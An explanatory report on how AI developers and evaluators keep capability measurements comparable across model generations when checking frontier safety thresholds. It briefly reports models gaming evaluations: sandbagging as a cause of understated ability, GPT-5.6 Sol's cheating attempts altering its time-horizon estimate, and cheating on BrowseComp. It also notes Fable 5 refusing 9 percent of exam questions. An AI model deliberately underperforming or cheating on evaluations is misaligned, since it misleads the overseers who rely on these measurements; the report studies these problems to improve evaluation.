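# Keeping capability measurements comparable across model generations for risk thresholds

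## Why safety commitments rest on comparing models

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which abilities would make its models dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do when it finds them. Frontier models are the most capable of their day. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in late 2023. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write frameworks, four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published theirs, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and describe in it how they define and assess their thresholds.

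In a framework that covers biological weapons, for example, the developer begins with a threat, an account of how someone could use a model to do great harm. The threat might be that a person with an undergraduate science degree gets a model's help to make and release a known pathogen. From this the developer derives a capability threshold, the level of ability at which more protection becomes necessary, such as the ability to give that person significant help. An evaluation, a structured test of the model, supplies evidence on whether the model has reached that level. If staff weigh the evidence and decide that it has, the developer adds safeguards such as filters on what the model will answer, tighter security around the files that contain it, or a restriction or halt on its release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an association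 of large developers, describes this as an "if-then" structure, with a later check on whether the model is safe enough to deploy once the safeguards are in place.

The scheme is attractive because a developer does not have to pay for heavy protection before a model warrants it, but should have it in place when one does. This timing is only as good as the evaluation, so if the test understates the model's ability, the safeguards come late.

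Most frameworks base their thresholds on models' abilities rather than on the amount of computation used in training, though computation is easier to measure. Both are indirect proxies for risk, but the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes abilities as more directly linked to it.

### What a capability measurement consists of

An evaluation suite is a set of tasks with scoring rules, used together to measure an ability. Engineers at Anthropic call each attempt at a task a trial, and they run several because a model's output varies between runs. The model runs inside a harness, which is software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and limits its time and how much text it can produce. A multiple-choice quiz needs very little of this software, but an agent that works for hours on a computer needs a lot, so NAAIMES (2026),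 an international network of government AI institutes, treats the design of the harness and of the closed environment around the agent as further sources of difficulty.

Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability, for instance through better prompts, better tools or extra training on the kind of task being tested. Two teams can give the same test suite to the same model and report different scores because one of them tried harder.

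Interpreting a score requires a baseline, either an earlier model's result or a human result. A human baseline depends on who is tested. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says its human baseline comes from professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of relevant experience on average. Students would have produced a different baseline.

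Test suites also saturate, meaning that strong models score so near the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes them. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. From 2024 on, leading models all scored between 88 and 93 percent. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the remaining differences could be noise, since about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. Saturation tends to occur within a few model generations, where a generation is a new model, or a new version of one, that replaces or surpasses its predecessor.

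### Showing that a model is below a threshold, or above it

To show that a model is below a risk threshold, testers choose an ability the model would need in order to be dangerous and check that the model lacks it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls such an ability a "bottleneck". Laboratory skill is the usual example. If experts believe that novices fail to make a pathogen because they lack this skill, and novices working with the model still perform well below expert level, then the bottleneck remains. The test task can be much easier than causing the harm itself, which keeps the test manageable. However, this reasoning holds only if the model fails because it lacks the ability, rather than because the prompts were poor, it refused to answer, or it deliberately underperformed (testers call this sandbagging). A determined user might get around any of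 these other causes, so weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

Showing that a model is above a threshold requires a task that closely resembles the harm. In the most realistic tests, novices act out the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and testers compare the groups' success rates. A clear success is strong evidence that the model is above the threshold, while a failure is weaker evidence that it is below. These trials also take more time and people than automated tests.

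Passing the easier tests does not prove that a model is dangerous, but its developer can no longer cite those tests as evidence that it is safe. This happened early in biology. LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, appeared in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 percent on the part about correcting laboratory instructions, against about 79 percent for human experts with internet access, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. A developer in that position can adopt safeguards as a precaution or move to a harder and slower assessment.

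### Absolute and relative triggers

A trigger is the observation that starts an obligation. Some triggers are absolute, meaning that they are met when a model can do a specific thing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes requiring enhanced safeguards once a model completes every step of a simulated cyber attack called TLO at a rate distinguishable from zero. The test would use a fixed harness, a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and a number of trials chosen in advance. No model from before 2026 had completed the whole attack. GPT-5.5 then did so in two of ten trials and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. The case for this trigger is that people can disagree at length over whether the right cut-off is 30 or 50 percent, but much less over whether a model has ever succeeded.

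Two developers could both adopt the rule "any success counts" and still reach opposite findings on the same model if they ran different numbers of trials. If a model succeeds one time in twenty, ten trials would produce no successes about 60 percent of the time, and fifty trials would produce none about 8 percent of the time.

Other triggers are relative. They apply when a model is much more capable than the last one assessed, or when capabilities are rising much faster than before. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers decide in advance how large an improvement calls for a full assessment, however distant the threshold seems, to guard against sudden jumps. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises one Anthropic threshold as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is plausibly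 the cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, a researcher at METR, concluded from METR's public report on the company that it had already met it.

Relative triggers require comparing models, and in practice absolute triggers usually do too, because nobody has a test that gives a plain yes or no on whether a model can fully automate AI research. Evaluators can instead compare a new model with an earlier one, which people have used for months and whose effects they know. If the new model is weaker than one that proved safe without safeguards, it is presumably safe too. If it is similar in ability to a model that is safe with certain safeguards, it is presumably safe with the same safeguards. If it is somewhat better than every predecessor, evaluators have to judge how much better it is and how far the earlier models were from the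 threshold.

METR's 2026 evaluations drew conclusions about risk by comparing models. In June METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's ability. The tasks did not provide one, because the model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR still judged it likely that Mythos 5 could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, because the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance over earlier models. Later that month METR (2026) concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the company's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR's own main measurement had failed, so it relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked primarily from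 information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and from what it knew of earlier models and trends. The leading conclusion of METR (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.2 was that the model is "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks."

Comparing models is a sensible way to reason about risk thresholds. Far from a threshold, even a large error in the comparison would not change the conclusion about whether a model has crossed it. Close to the threshold, a small benchmark gain may matter a great deal, and whether an obligation has begun depends on the quality of the measurement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

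The choice of baseline can also determine whether a model triggers an assessment. Suppose a rule requires a full assessment whenever a model scores 20 percent above its baseline, and each release scores 10 percent above the one before. If the baseline is the previous release, seven releases will nearly double the score without triggering an assessment. If the baseline is the last fully assessed model, the second release will trigger one. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns more broadly that developers who compare new models with earlier AI, rather than with what people can do without AI, may come to accept a level of danger they would once have refused, because they see it as ordinary progress. The Frontier Model Forum calls the cumulative effect "risk creep". A baseline fixed at a past date avoids this, but it holds a careful developer to a standard that its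 competitors may have dropped.

### When two measurements are comparable

Two capability measurements are comparable when any difference between the scores comes only from a difference between the models. This requires five conditions, each of which has failed in practice or could easily fail.

1. Both tests measure the same ability. Models have kept improving at coding while METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so a rise in a coding score is poor evidence of a rise in research judgement.

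2. The tasks are the same, or something links them, such as a group of tasks or models common to both tests from which a statistical model can build a single scale. GPT-4.1's 90.2 percent on MMLU and o3-mini's 13.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, do not by themselves reveal which model is better.

3. The testing conditions are the same. An Anthropic engineer found that a newer model's habit of limiting its database queries happened to sidestep a defect in the harness, and much of its apparent improvement vanished after the repair, as Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts.

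4. The scoring is the same. METR's runs of GPT-5.6 Sol put the length of task at which it succeeds half the time at about 11 hours if attempts to cheat count as failures, 71 hours if METR discards them, and over 270 hours if they count as successes.

5. The test has room above and below both models. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, and the estimate of how long a task it could manage came with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

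A relative trigger needs a test on which older models score above zero. This is easy to forget because it matters little for an absolute trigger. The TLO attack works as a tripwire because older models all scored zero on it, but nobody can say how many times better than zero a score of six successes in ten is. The third condition is also less simple than it sounds. In the Arize case, both models had used the same harness, but the defect held back only one of them. Testers cannot yet rely on settled practice here. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency's early 2026 request for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge."

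Missing baselines are one of three practical problems that account for much of the difficulty. The earlier model may never have been run on the test used for the new one, or no human may have taken it. Collecting human results is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, assuming someone with the right experience would give up several weeks for it.

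Another problem is mixed difficulty, where one number summarises both easy and hard tasks. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while above that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but a trigger defined as a tenfold rise in the horizon would treat them alike.

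The tests themselves also change. In November 2026, METR added tasks to its suite that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. It had good reason to, because the old suite had little room left for higher scores. The title of the accompanying post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), goes on to say that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". After such a change, the difference between a new model's score on the new suite and an old model's score on the old one reflects both the change in model and the change in tests.

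## Missing baselines

Running the new test on the old model would show how much of a score difference comes from the models rather than the tests, but often nobody has done this. Lacking a result for the old model prevents different conclusions than lacking a human result.

Without a result for the earlier model, an evaluator cannot tell from a new model's score of, say, 70 percent how much more capable the new model is, and so cannot check a trigger that depends on the difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes such a trigger in the company's policy. If Anthropic releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis.

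Without a human result, an evaluator can see that a model has improved but not what the improvement means for risk. A developer who argues that a model is safe because it performs below experts needs to know how experts perform. Anthropic had human results for one task, designing RNA sequences, and could report that Mythos Preview's average beat the 75th percentile of participants from the top of the US labour market, but not the best of them. On an unpublished machine learning problem, outside testers found that Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights and Claude Opus 4.6 two, but nobody had measured people on the same task. The testers had human results only for a simplified version, from which they estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to reach what the model had found. METR has not timed people on its newest long tasks either.

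### What developers disclose

In spring 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published unusually detailed reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the chemical and biological tests in these reports against STREAM, a reporting standard with 28 criteria. Under STREAM, developers should report a human baseline and describe who the people were and how they took the test, or explain why they have no baseline and offer another comparison. For most tests, two of the three analysts applied the criteria separately. All three then settled the disagreements and sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

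OpenAI's best-documented test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, Anthropic's 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's 5 of 19. All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for it, but Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, though it alone gave confidence intervals. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Readers could not have learned this from the original report, and it matters a great deal to any argument that a model is still worse than experts.

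Reed and colleagues point out a flaw in the repair. On the virology test, the experts had to identify every correct answer, while the model had to pick only one. The experts would presumably have scored higher on the easier version, so the comparison overstates the model's ability relative to theirs.

OpenAI had also used the easier version, and o3 scored 59 percent on it, the same as the earlier o1. SecureBio, which built the test, later gave both models the harder version, and o3 scored 44 percent against 35 for o1. That relative rise of about 26 percent would have triggered a full assessment under a rule that requires one after a 20 percent rise, but the results on the easier version would not have.

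Three reports from one spring are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues chose companies that already disclosed more than most. But developers were still leaving out baselines in November 2026. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* covers fourteen tests. It has results for Anthropic's earlier models on all of them, but lacks results for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on seven and for OpenAI's models on three. It has no column for human scores. On one cybersecurity test, the companies' scores come from different tasks, so OpenAI's 61 percent is not a baseline for Anthropic's 76.3 percent, even though they appear in the same row.

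### A hard case: Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced 3,000 expert-written questions in dozens of subjects. The best score in early 2025 was 8 percent. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of models, replaced the exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent. In November, Anthropic reported results on the older exam for both Opus 5.5 and the new Claude Fable 5.2, this time with tools.

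| Model | Test | Tools | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model of early 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam | No | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | HLE-Diamond | No | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | Yes | 67.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Humanity's Last Exam | Yes | 74.2% |

Fable 5.2's score of 74.2 percent and Opus 5.5's 67.7 percent are comparable because Anthropic reports both for the same exam, with tools and at each model's highest effort. However, the 6.5-point lead is between the products rather than the underlying models, because Anthropic's safeguards were on, and they pass some of Fable 5.2's biology and security questions to less capable models.

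The rise from 8 to 74.2 percent is good evidence that models improved enormously, but not of how much. Tools account for some of the rise. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of the exam's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8 percent without tools and 64.7 percent with them, though the gain of 7.9 points need not be the same for other models. The questions also changed. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, describes removing questions that a web search easily answered and replacing some of them, which left 2,500. A model that scored 8 percent on the original 3,000 questions answered 240 correctly. If all 240 remained in a set of 2,500, its score would rise to only 9.6 percent, though the replacement questions could raise or lower it. These effects are far too small to explain a gap of 66 points. The two scores could therefore support a rule based on whether models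 have improved substantially, but not one based on whether a score has risen by a set multiple.

Fable 5.2's 74.2 percent should not be compared with Opus 5.5's 68 percent on HLE-Diamond, since the models, questions and tool use all differ. Artificial Analysis warns that even its own scores on the two exams are not directly comparable. It used 2,158 text-only questions for the older exam, whereas HLE-Diamond includes 272 questions with images.

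Opus 5.5's two results are almost identical, which makes them the easiest to misread as evidence that the exams are interchangeable. Taking tools away should lower a score, and removing faulty questions should raise a strong model's score, so the two changes may have cancelled out.

Testing Fable 5.2 on HLE-Diamond without tools, with the same tester, would show how it compares with Opus 5.5 on that benchmark. Testing the best model of early 2025 under the same conditions would allow all three to be compared. If the developer no longer offers that older model, anyone who saved its answers in 2025 could rescore them on the questions that HLE-Diamond keeps unchanged.

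### Ways to fill the gap

The strongest remedy is to rerun the old model under the new conditions, which is cheap compared with testing people. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* reports that running Opus 5.5 through a whole index of tests cost $8,708.20, about what Lee estimated for one person's attempt at one 160-hour task. The total cost grows with the number of old models, and METR retested 14 of 33 when it revised its suite.

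Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview show why old scores need checking. Anthropic found a bug in its automated AI research tasks that limited models to 200,000 tokens of context, the text a model can take into account at once, even if they could handle a million. It reran Claude Opus 4.6 and published the updated scores beside Mythos Preview's. Comparing Mythos Preview with the old scores could have made some of the bug fix's effect look like a gain in capability. The changes did not affect Anthropic's earlier conclusions about risk. Recent models pass almost all of these tasks, so Anthropic now reports them only to compare generations, not to show that a model is below its threshold. Anthropic also corrected grading errors on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and warned that the new figures may not match those it had published before.

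Even after a rerun, evaluators have to decide which conditions make a fair comparison. One of the research tasks measures how much a model can speed up a piece of code. With the standard harness, Opus 4.6 reached a 190-fold speedup and Mythos Preview reached 399-fold. But Opus 4.6 had reached 427-fold with an experimental harness. Mythos Preview is therefore ahead if both models use the standard harness, but behind if the comparison uses each model's best known result.

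Rescoring saved answers takes less compute than rerunning a test, but it can produce misleading scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes how the company revised the model's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, after improving its detection of cheating. For the single-agent version, the company marked three suspect answers as wrong. For the multi-agent version, it found eleven suspect answers, removed the leaked material and reran those problems, and eight of the answers were still correct. The rerun lowered the score by 0.24 points, while marking all eleven as wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9. The company rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup, so a later comparison with another single-agent setup would mix old and new scoring.

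When a full rerun is too expensive, testers can give the old model a random subset of the tasks. This reduces the cost proportionally but makes the score less precise. For a model with true success rate *p* on *n* randomly chosen tasks, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a success rate of 50 percent, 100 tasks give a standard error of 5 points and a 95 percent range of about 10 points either way, too wide to detect the gap between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Halving the range takes four times as many tasks. Giving both models the same subset helps, since an unusually hard draw then affects both.

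The subset must be random. Artificial Analysis uses 40 of the 70 physics problems in CritPt v2, having dropped the 30 that seven leading models solved on every attempt. Suppose one of those seven solved 42 problems on the full set, or 60 percent. Thirty of those were dropped, so it would score 12 out of 40, or 30 percent, on the subset. Someone who compared a new model's score on the subset with the older model's 60 percent could mistake a large advance for a decline.

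A weaker remedy is to bound the missing score using a related test. If o1 scores 35 percent when it must find every correct answer, it should do at least that well when it has to find only one. Such a bound takes almost no work to produce, but it may be too loose to be useful. It also assumes that a model does at least as well on an easier test, which isn't always true. Anthropic asked models to exploit bugs in the Firefox browser, then repeated the test without the two most exploitable bugs. That should have made the test harder, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better. Anthropic's explanation is that the model had recognised those two bugs as promising and spent its effort on them, but couldn't exploit them.

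The last resort is to estimate the missing score by linking, which uses the old model's results on other tests. This needs no new run, but it works only if enough models have taken enough of the same tests. Anthropic describes the overlap between its internal and external data as sparse, and its estimates are less certain for models that have taken fewer tests.

### Models that are no longer available

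A rerun requires access to the old model. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first in its index, four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 was unavailable. Until Anthropic restored access, outside testers could not have used it as a baseline on a new test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests for a different reason. Anthropic keeps users' data from Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, and the foundation did not want to expose its private questions.

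Even if a model is still available, it may not be the same system that testers measured before. Fable 5 refused 9 percent of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam and scored 53 percent. If the refusals counted as failures, its score without them might have been anywhere from 53 to 62 percent. If Opus 4.8 answered those questions instead, as it did in some tests, up to 9 of the 53 points could come from Opus's answers. Anthropic has since changed Fable 5's biology safeguards so that they block fewer harmless questions. A rerun today could therefore produce a higher score with no change in the underlying model.

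In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released or used heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic can therefore rerun tests on its old models, but it did not promise outside testers continued access to retired ones. To repeat an old test exactly, Anthropic would also have to keep the test harness, the settings and the safeguards.

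Models with downloadable weights avoid most of this problem, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run them again. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale of one of its office-work tests by assigning a rating of 1600 to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has downloadable weights. On another, it assigns 1000 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose weights are not public. If OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.5, testers could still compare new models with the work it had already produced, but nobody outside the company could run it on new tasks.

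## Tests of mixed difficulty and reporting by difficulty level

Comparing average scores from two tests can be misleading if the tests contain different shares of easy and hard tasks. Suppose an old suite has 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, while its replacement has 40 easy and 60 hard. Testers ran the old model only on the old suite and the new model only on the new one.

| Model | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Average with 80 easy, 20 hard | Average with 40 easy, 60 hard |
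|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90% | 10% | 74% | 42% |
| New | 95% | 40% | 84% | 62% |

The new model is slightly better than the old one at easy tasks and solves four times as large a share of the hard ones. Yet the developer's headline scores would be 74 percent for the old model and 62 percent for the new one, only because most of the new model's tasks were hard.

Testers can correct for this by reweighting. They calculate a success rate for each stratum, a group of tasks of similar difficulty, and then average those rates with the same weights for both models. With the old suite's weights, the new model averages 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84 percent, a gain of 10 points. With the new suite's weights, the old model averages 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 10 = 42 percent, so the gain is 20 points. Reweighting requires no new test runs, but it assumes that the hard tasks in both suites are about equally hard.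 If the new suite's hard tasks are harder, reweighting understates the gain.

Each answer is correct for its own mix of tasks. If hard tasks make up a share *w* of the total, the gain is 5 + 25*w* points, which ranges from 5 to 30. Suppose a rule requires a full assessment after a 20 percent rise. The score rises by 48 percent with the new weights and 14 percent with the old ones, so only the new weights would trigger an assessment. A trigger based on an average therefore needs weights fixed in advance, because a developer that could pick them after seeing the results could decide whether to assess the model.

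The choice of weights can even determine whether the new model scores higher than the old one. If the new model had solved only 80 percent of the easy tasks, its average would be 2 points lower than the old model's with the old weights and 14 points higher with the new ones.

### What makes a task hard

Reweighting needs a definition of difficulty that means the same thing in every suite. METR uses the time a skilled person takes to complete a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the logarithm of this time and models' average success on a task had a correlation of 0.91 in absolute value. The average correlation between two models' results was only 0.73. But the time depends on the person. On problems in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. A repair that takes a maintainer 10 minutes might take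 a contractor 50 minutes to 3 hours, and so could fall into a different stratum.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its hacking tasks by the expertise they require. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice (roughly one to three years in cybersecurity), practitioner (three to ten years) and expert (ten years or more). Experts can assign these levels without timing anyone, and safety frameworks describe attackers in similar terms. The levels are broad, though, and a long, tedious task may need very little expertise.

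A cheap alternative is to measure difficulty by how long it takes the first team in a hacking contest to solve a challenge. This time depends heavily on who enters. The fastest of 500 teams will usually beat the fastest of 20, so the same challenge looks easier in a bigger contest. A challenge also looks harder than it is if strong teams leave it until last.

Experts can also rate what a task demands. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote scoring guides for 18 demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0 to "5+", with three example questions per level. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally wasn't looking might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Having people rate every question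 would cost too much, so GPT-4o applied the guides to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, together called ADeLe. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

A model's ability on one of these scales is the level at which it solves half the questions, counting only questions that demand no higher level on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B's ability on the scale for knowledge of the natural sciences was 4.3, and it solved 62 percent of the roughly 3,800 questions counted. If testers repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times each, its overall score would fall below 40 percent, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change.

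ADeLe also separates a task's length from the skill it requires. Ten sums scored as one question are harder than a single sum, since a model that gets each sum right 95 percent of the time gets all ten right only 60 percent of the time. But they require no more skill at arithmetic, so the extra difficulty belongs on a "volume" scale. ADeLe's first version covers only text. Its top category includes everything from level 5 upwards, so testers will need to add levels to tell the strongest models apart.

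Finally, testers can estimate difficulty from models' own results, counting a task as hard if most models fail it. An item response model does this statistically by estimating task difficulty and model ability together on one scale. The five definitions produce different difficulty ratings when different tasks are hard for people and for models.

| Definition of difficulty | Operating an unfamiliar program by sight (easy for people, hard for models) | Recalling an obscure fact from a specialist field (hard for most people, easy for models) |
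|---|---|---|
| Human completion time | Easy | Hard, unless the person timed is a specialist |
| Required expertise | Easy | Hard |
| Time to first human solution | Easy | Easy if any contestant is a specialist |
| Expert-rated demands | Easy, though ADeLe has no scale for vision | High on knowledge, low on reasoning |
| Models' own results | Hard | Easy |

Difficulty estimates based on models' own results fit both cases, but only because they define difficulty by those results. If a new training method teaches models to operate programs by sight, tasks that require this skill will be rated easier once the new models' results enter the estimate, and part of the models' improvement will look like a property of the tasks. Zhou and colleagues avoid such estimates because the population of AI systems changes so fast that each batch of new models can alter the scale. The population of human test-takers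 changes much more slowly.

A cruder form of the same mistake is to define the hard stratum as the tasks that the old model failed. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks, it will fail about 50 in one run, and testers will label those hard. Its score on the hard stratum is zero by construction, but the same model would solve about 25 of the 50 on a second run. Any new model would show the same improvement even if it were no more capable. Testers can prevent this by estimating difficulty from a group of models that excludes the two they want to compare, and then freezing the estimates. They should take the same precautions when estimating the difficulty of whole benchmarks.

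For safety purposes, it is better to define difficulty levels in human terms, because thresholds usually describe what some kind of person could do, and a task that requires ten years' experience still requires it after models improve. The drawback is that models will do unexpectedly well or badly on some tasks at each level. Much of this variation comes from mixing domains. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because models are poor at visual perception, so a level of "ten-minute tasks" drawn from both would have no clear meaning.

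### Results by difficulty level

Google DeepMind tests hacking ability with 50 challenges labelled by difficulty. In early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11: both trivial challenges, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. By the time of Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), only the hard challenges were still informative. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. On 13 new challenges that simulate entire attacks, Gemini 3 Pro solved none from start to finish.

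Google reported these results separately. The score of 11 out of 12 put the model above an alert threshold, meaning that a dangerous level may be near. The score of 0 out of 13 supported the conclusion that the model had not reached that level. Pooling the challenges would have hidden both findings. Gemini 3 Pro's combined score would have been 11 out of 25, or 44 percent, lower than the 50 percent that Gemini 2.5 models scored on the original 12.

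As with the TLO attack, the counts also depend on the number of attempts. Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. If two models had different numbers of attempts, that may explain part of the difference between their counts.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google also used separate test suites at undergraduate, graduate and professional level, according to a comparison of developers' safety tests by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. Google has since retired its other hacking tests because they added little to the 50 challenges. Dropping them saves effort in testing near the threshold, but it ends the series of scores that connected new models with much older ones.

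AISI's results show how quickly the most informative difficulty level can change. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Comparing models within a level is sound, but comparing results across levels is less sound because the token budgets differ. AISI charts the two lower levels with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the two upper levels with up to 50 million, so expert-level results benefit from a larger budget.

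Reporting results by difficulty level can also strengthen a finding that two models are equally capable. In mid-2026 AISI compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, with closed models on 70 of its 96 tasks, a subset it keeps for historical comparison. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels. Two models with equal averages could have quite different strengths, but if they score the same at every level, their overall scores will be equal however the levels are weighted.

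### The time horizon as a continuous scale

The time horizon applies the same idea without sorting tasks into groups. Each task keeps its own human completion time, and METR fits a curve that describes how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In Kwa and colleagues' version, the chance of success is

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability, and zero into one half, so the model has a 50 percent chance of completing a task whose length equals its horizon.

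Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon, the task length at which it would succeed four times in five, was about 15 minutes. If the logarithms are natural, these two figures imply that β is close to 1. When β equals 1, the odds of success are *h* divided by *t*, so the odds on a four-hour task were about one to four, or a 20 percent chance.

Like ADeLe's ability scores, the horizon does not fall just because testers add long tasks, if the curve fits the data. But the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it does not always fit, and METR acknowledges that a model's progress on hard tasks can lower its 80 percent horizon. If success improves only on long tasks, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter and predicts lower success on short tasks, even though the model does them as well as before. If a risk threshold is set on the 80 percent horizon, a model could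 therefore become more capable while its measured horizon moved further below the threshold. A table of success rates by task length would show the improvement on long tasks and no change on short ones.

The time a task takes people also leaves much of its difficulty for models unexplained. GPT-5 had a 50 percent time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 solved about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50 percent success rate at that length therefore mostly reflects which tasks it can do, and more attempts would not help with the third it always fails.

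Estimates for single models are imprecise. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's estimate. Even so, METR sees little sense in caring whether a model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best. A relative trigger based on a difference that small would mostly respond to noise.

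The scale is also limited by the length of the longest tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it was then using. AISI has the same problem in hacking, where only six of its tasks take people eight hours or more and the longest takes twelve. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. AISI can still calculate a horizon only because it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, which understates what they can do. Without the limit, models succeed too often for AISI to measure how their success rate falls as tasks get longer.

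### Whether long tasks differ in kind

One objection to the time horizon is that its long tasks differ from its short ones in more than length. The shortest tasks in METR's original suite were single steps, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. One eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor, which takes specialist knowledge and planning as well as time. A longer horizon might therefore come from better knowledge of programming, without any improvement in keeping a long project on course.

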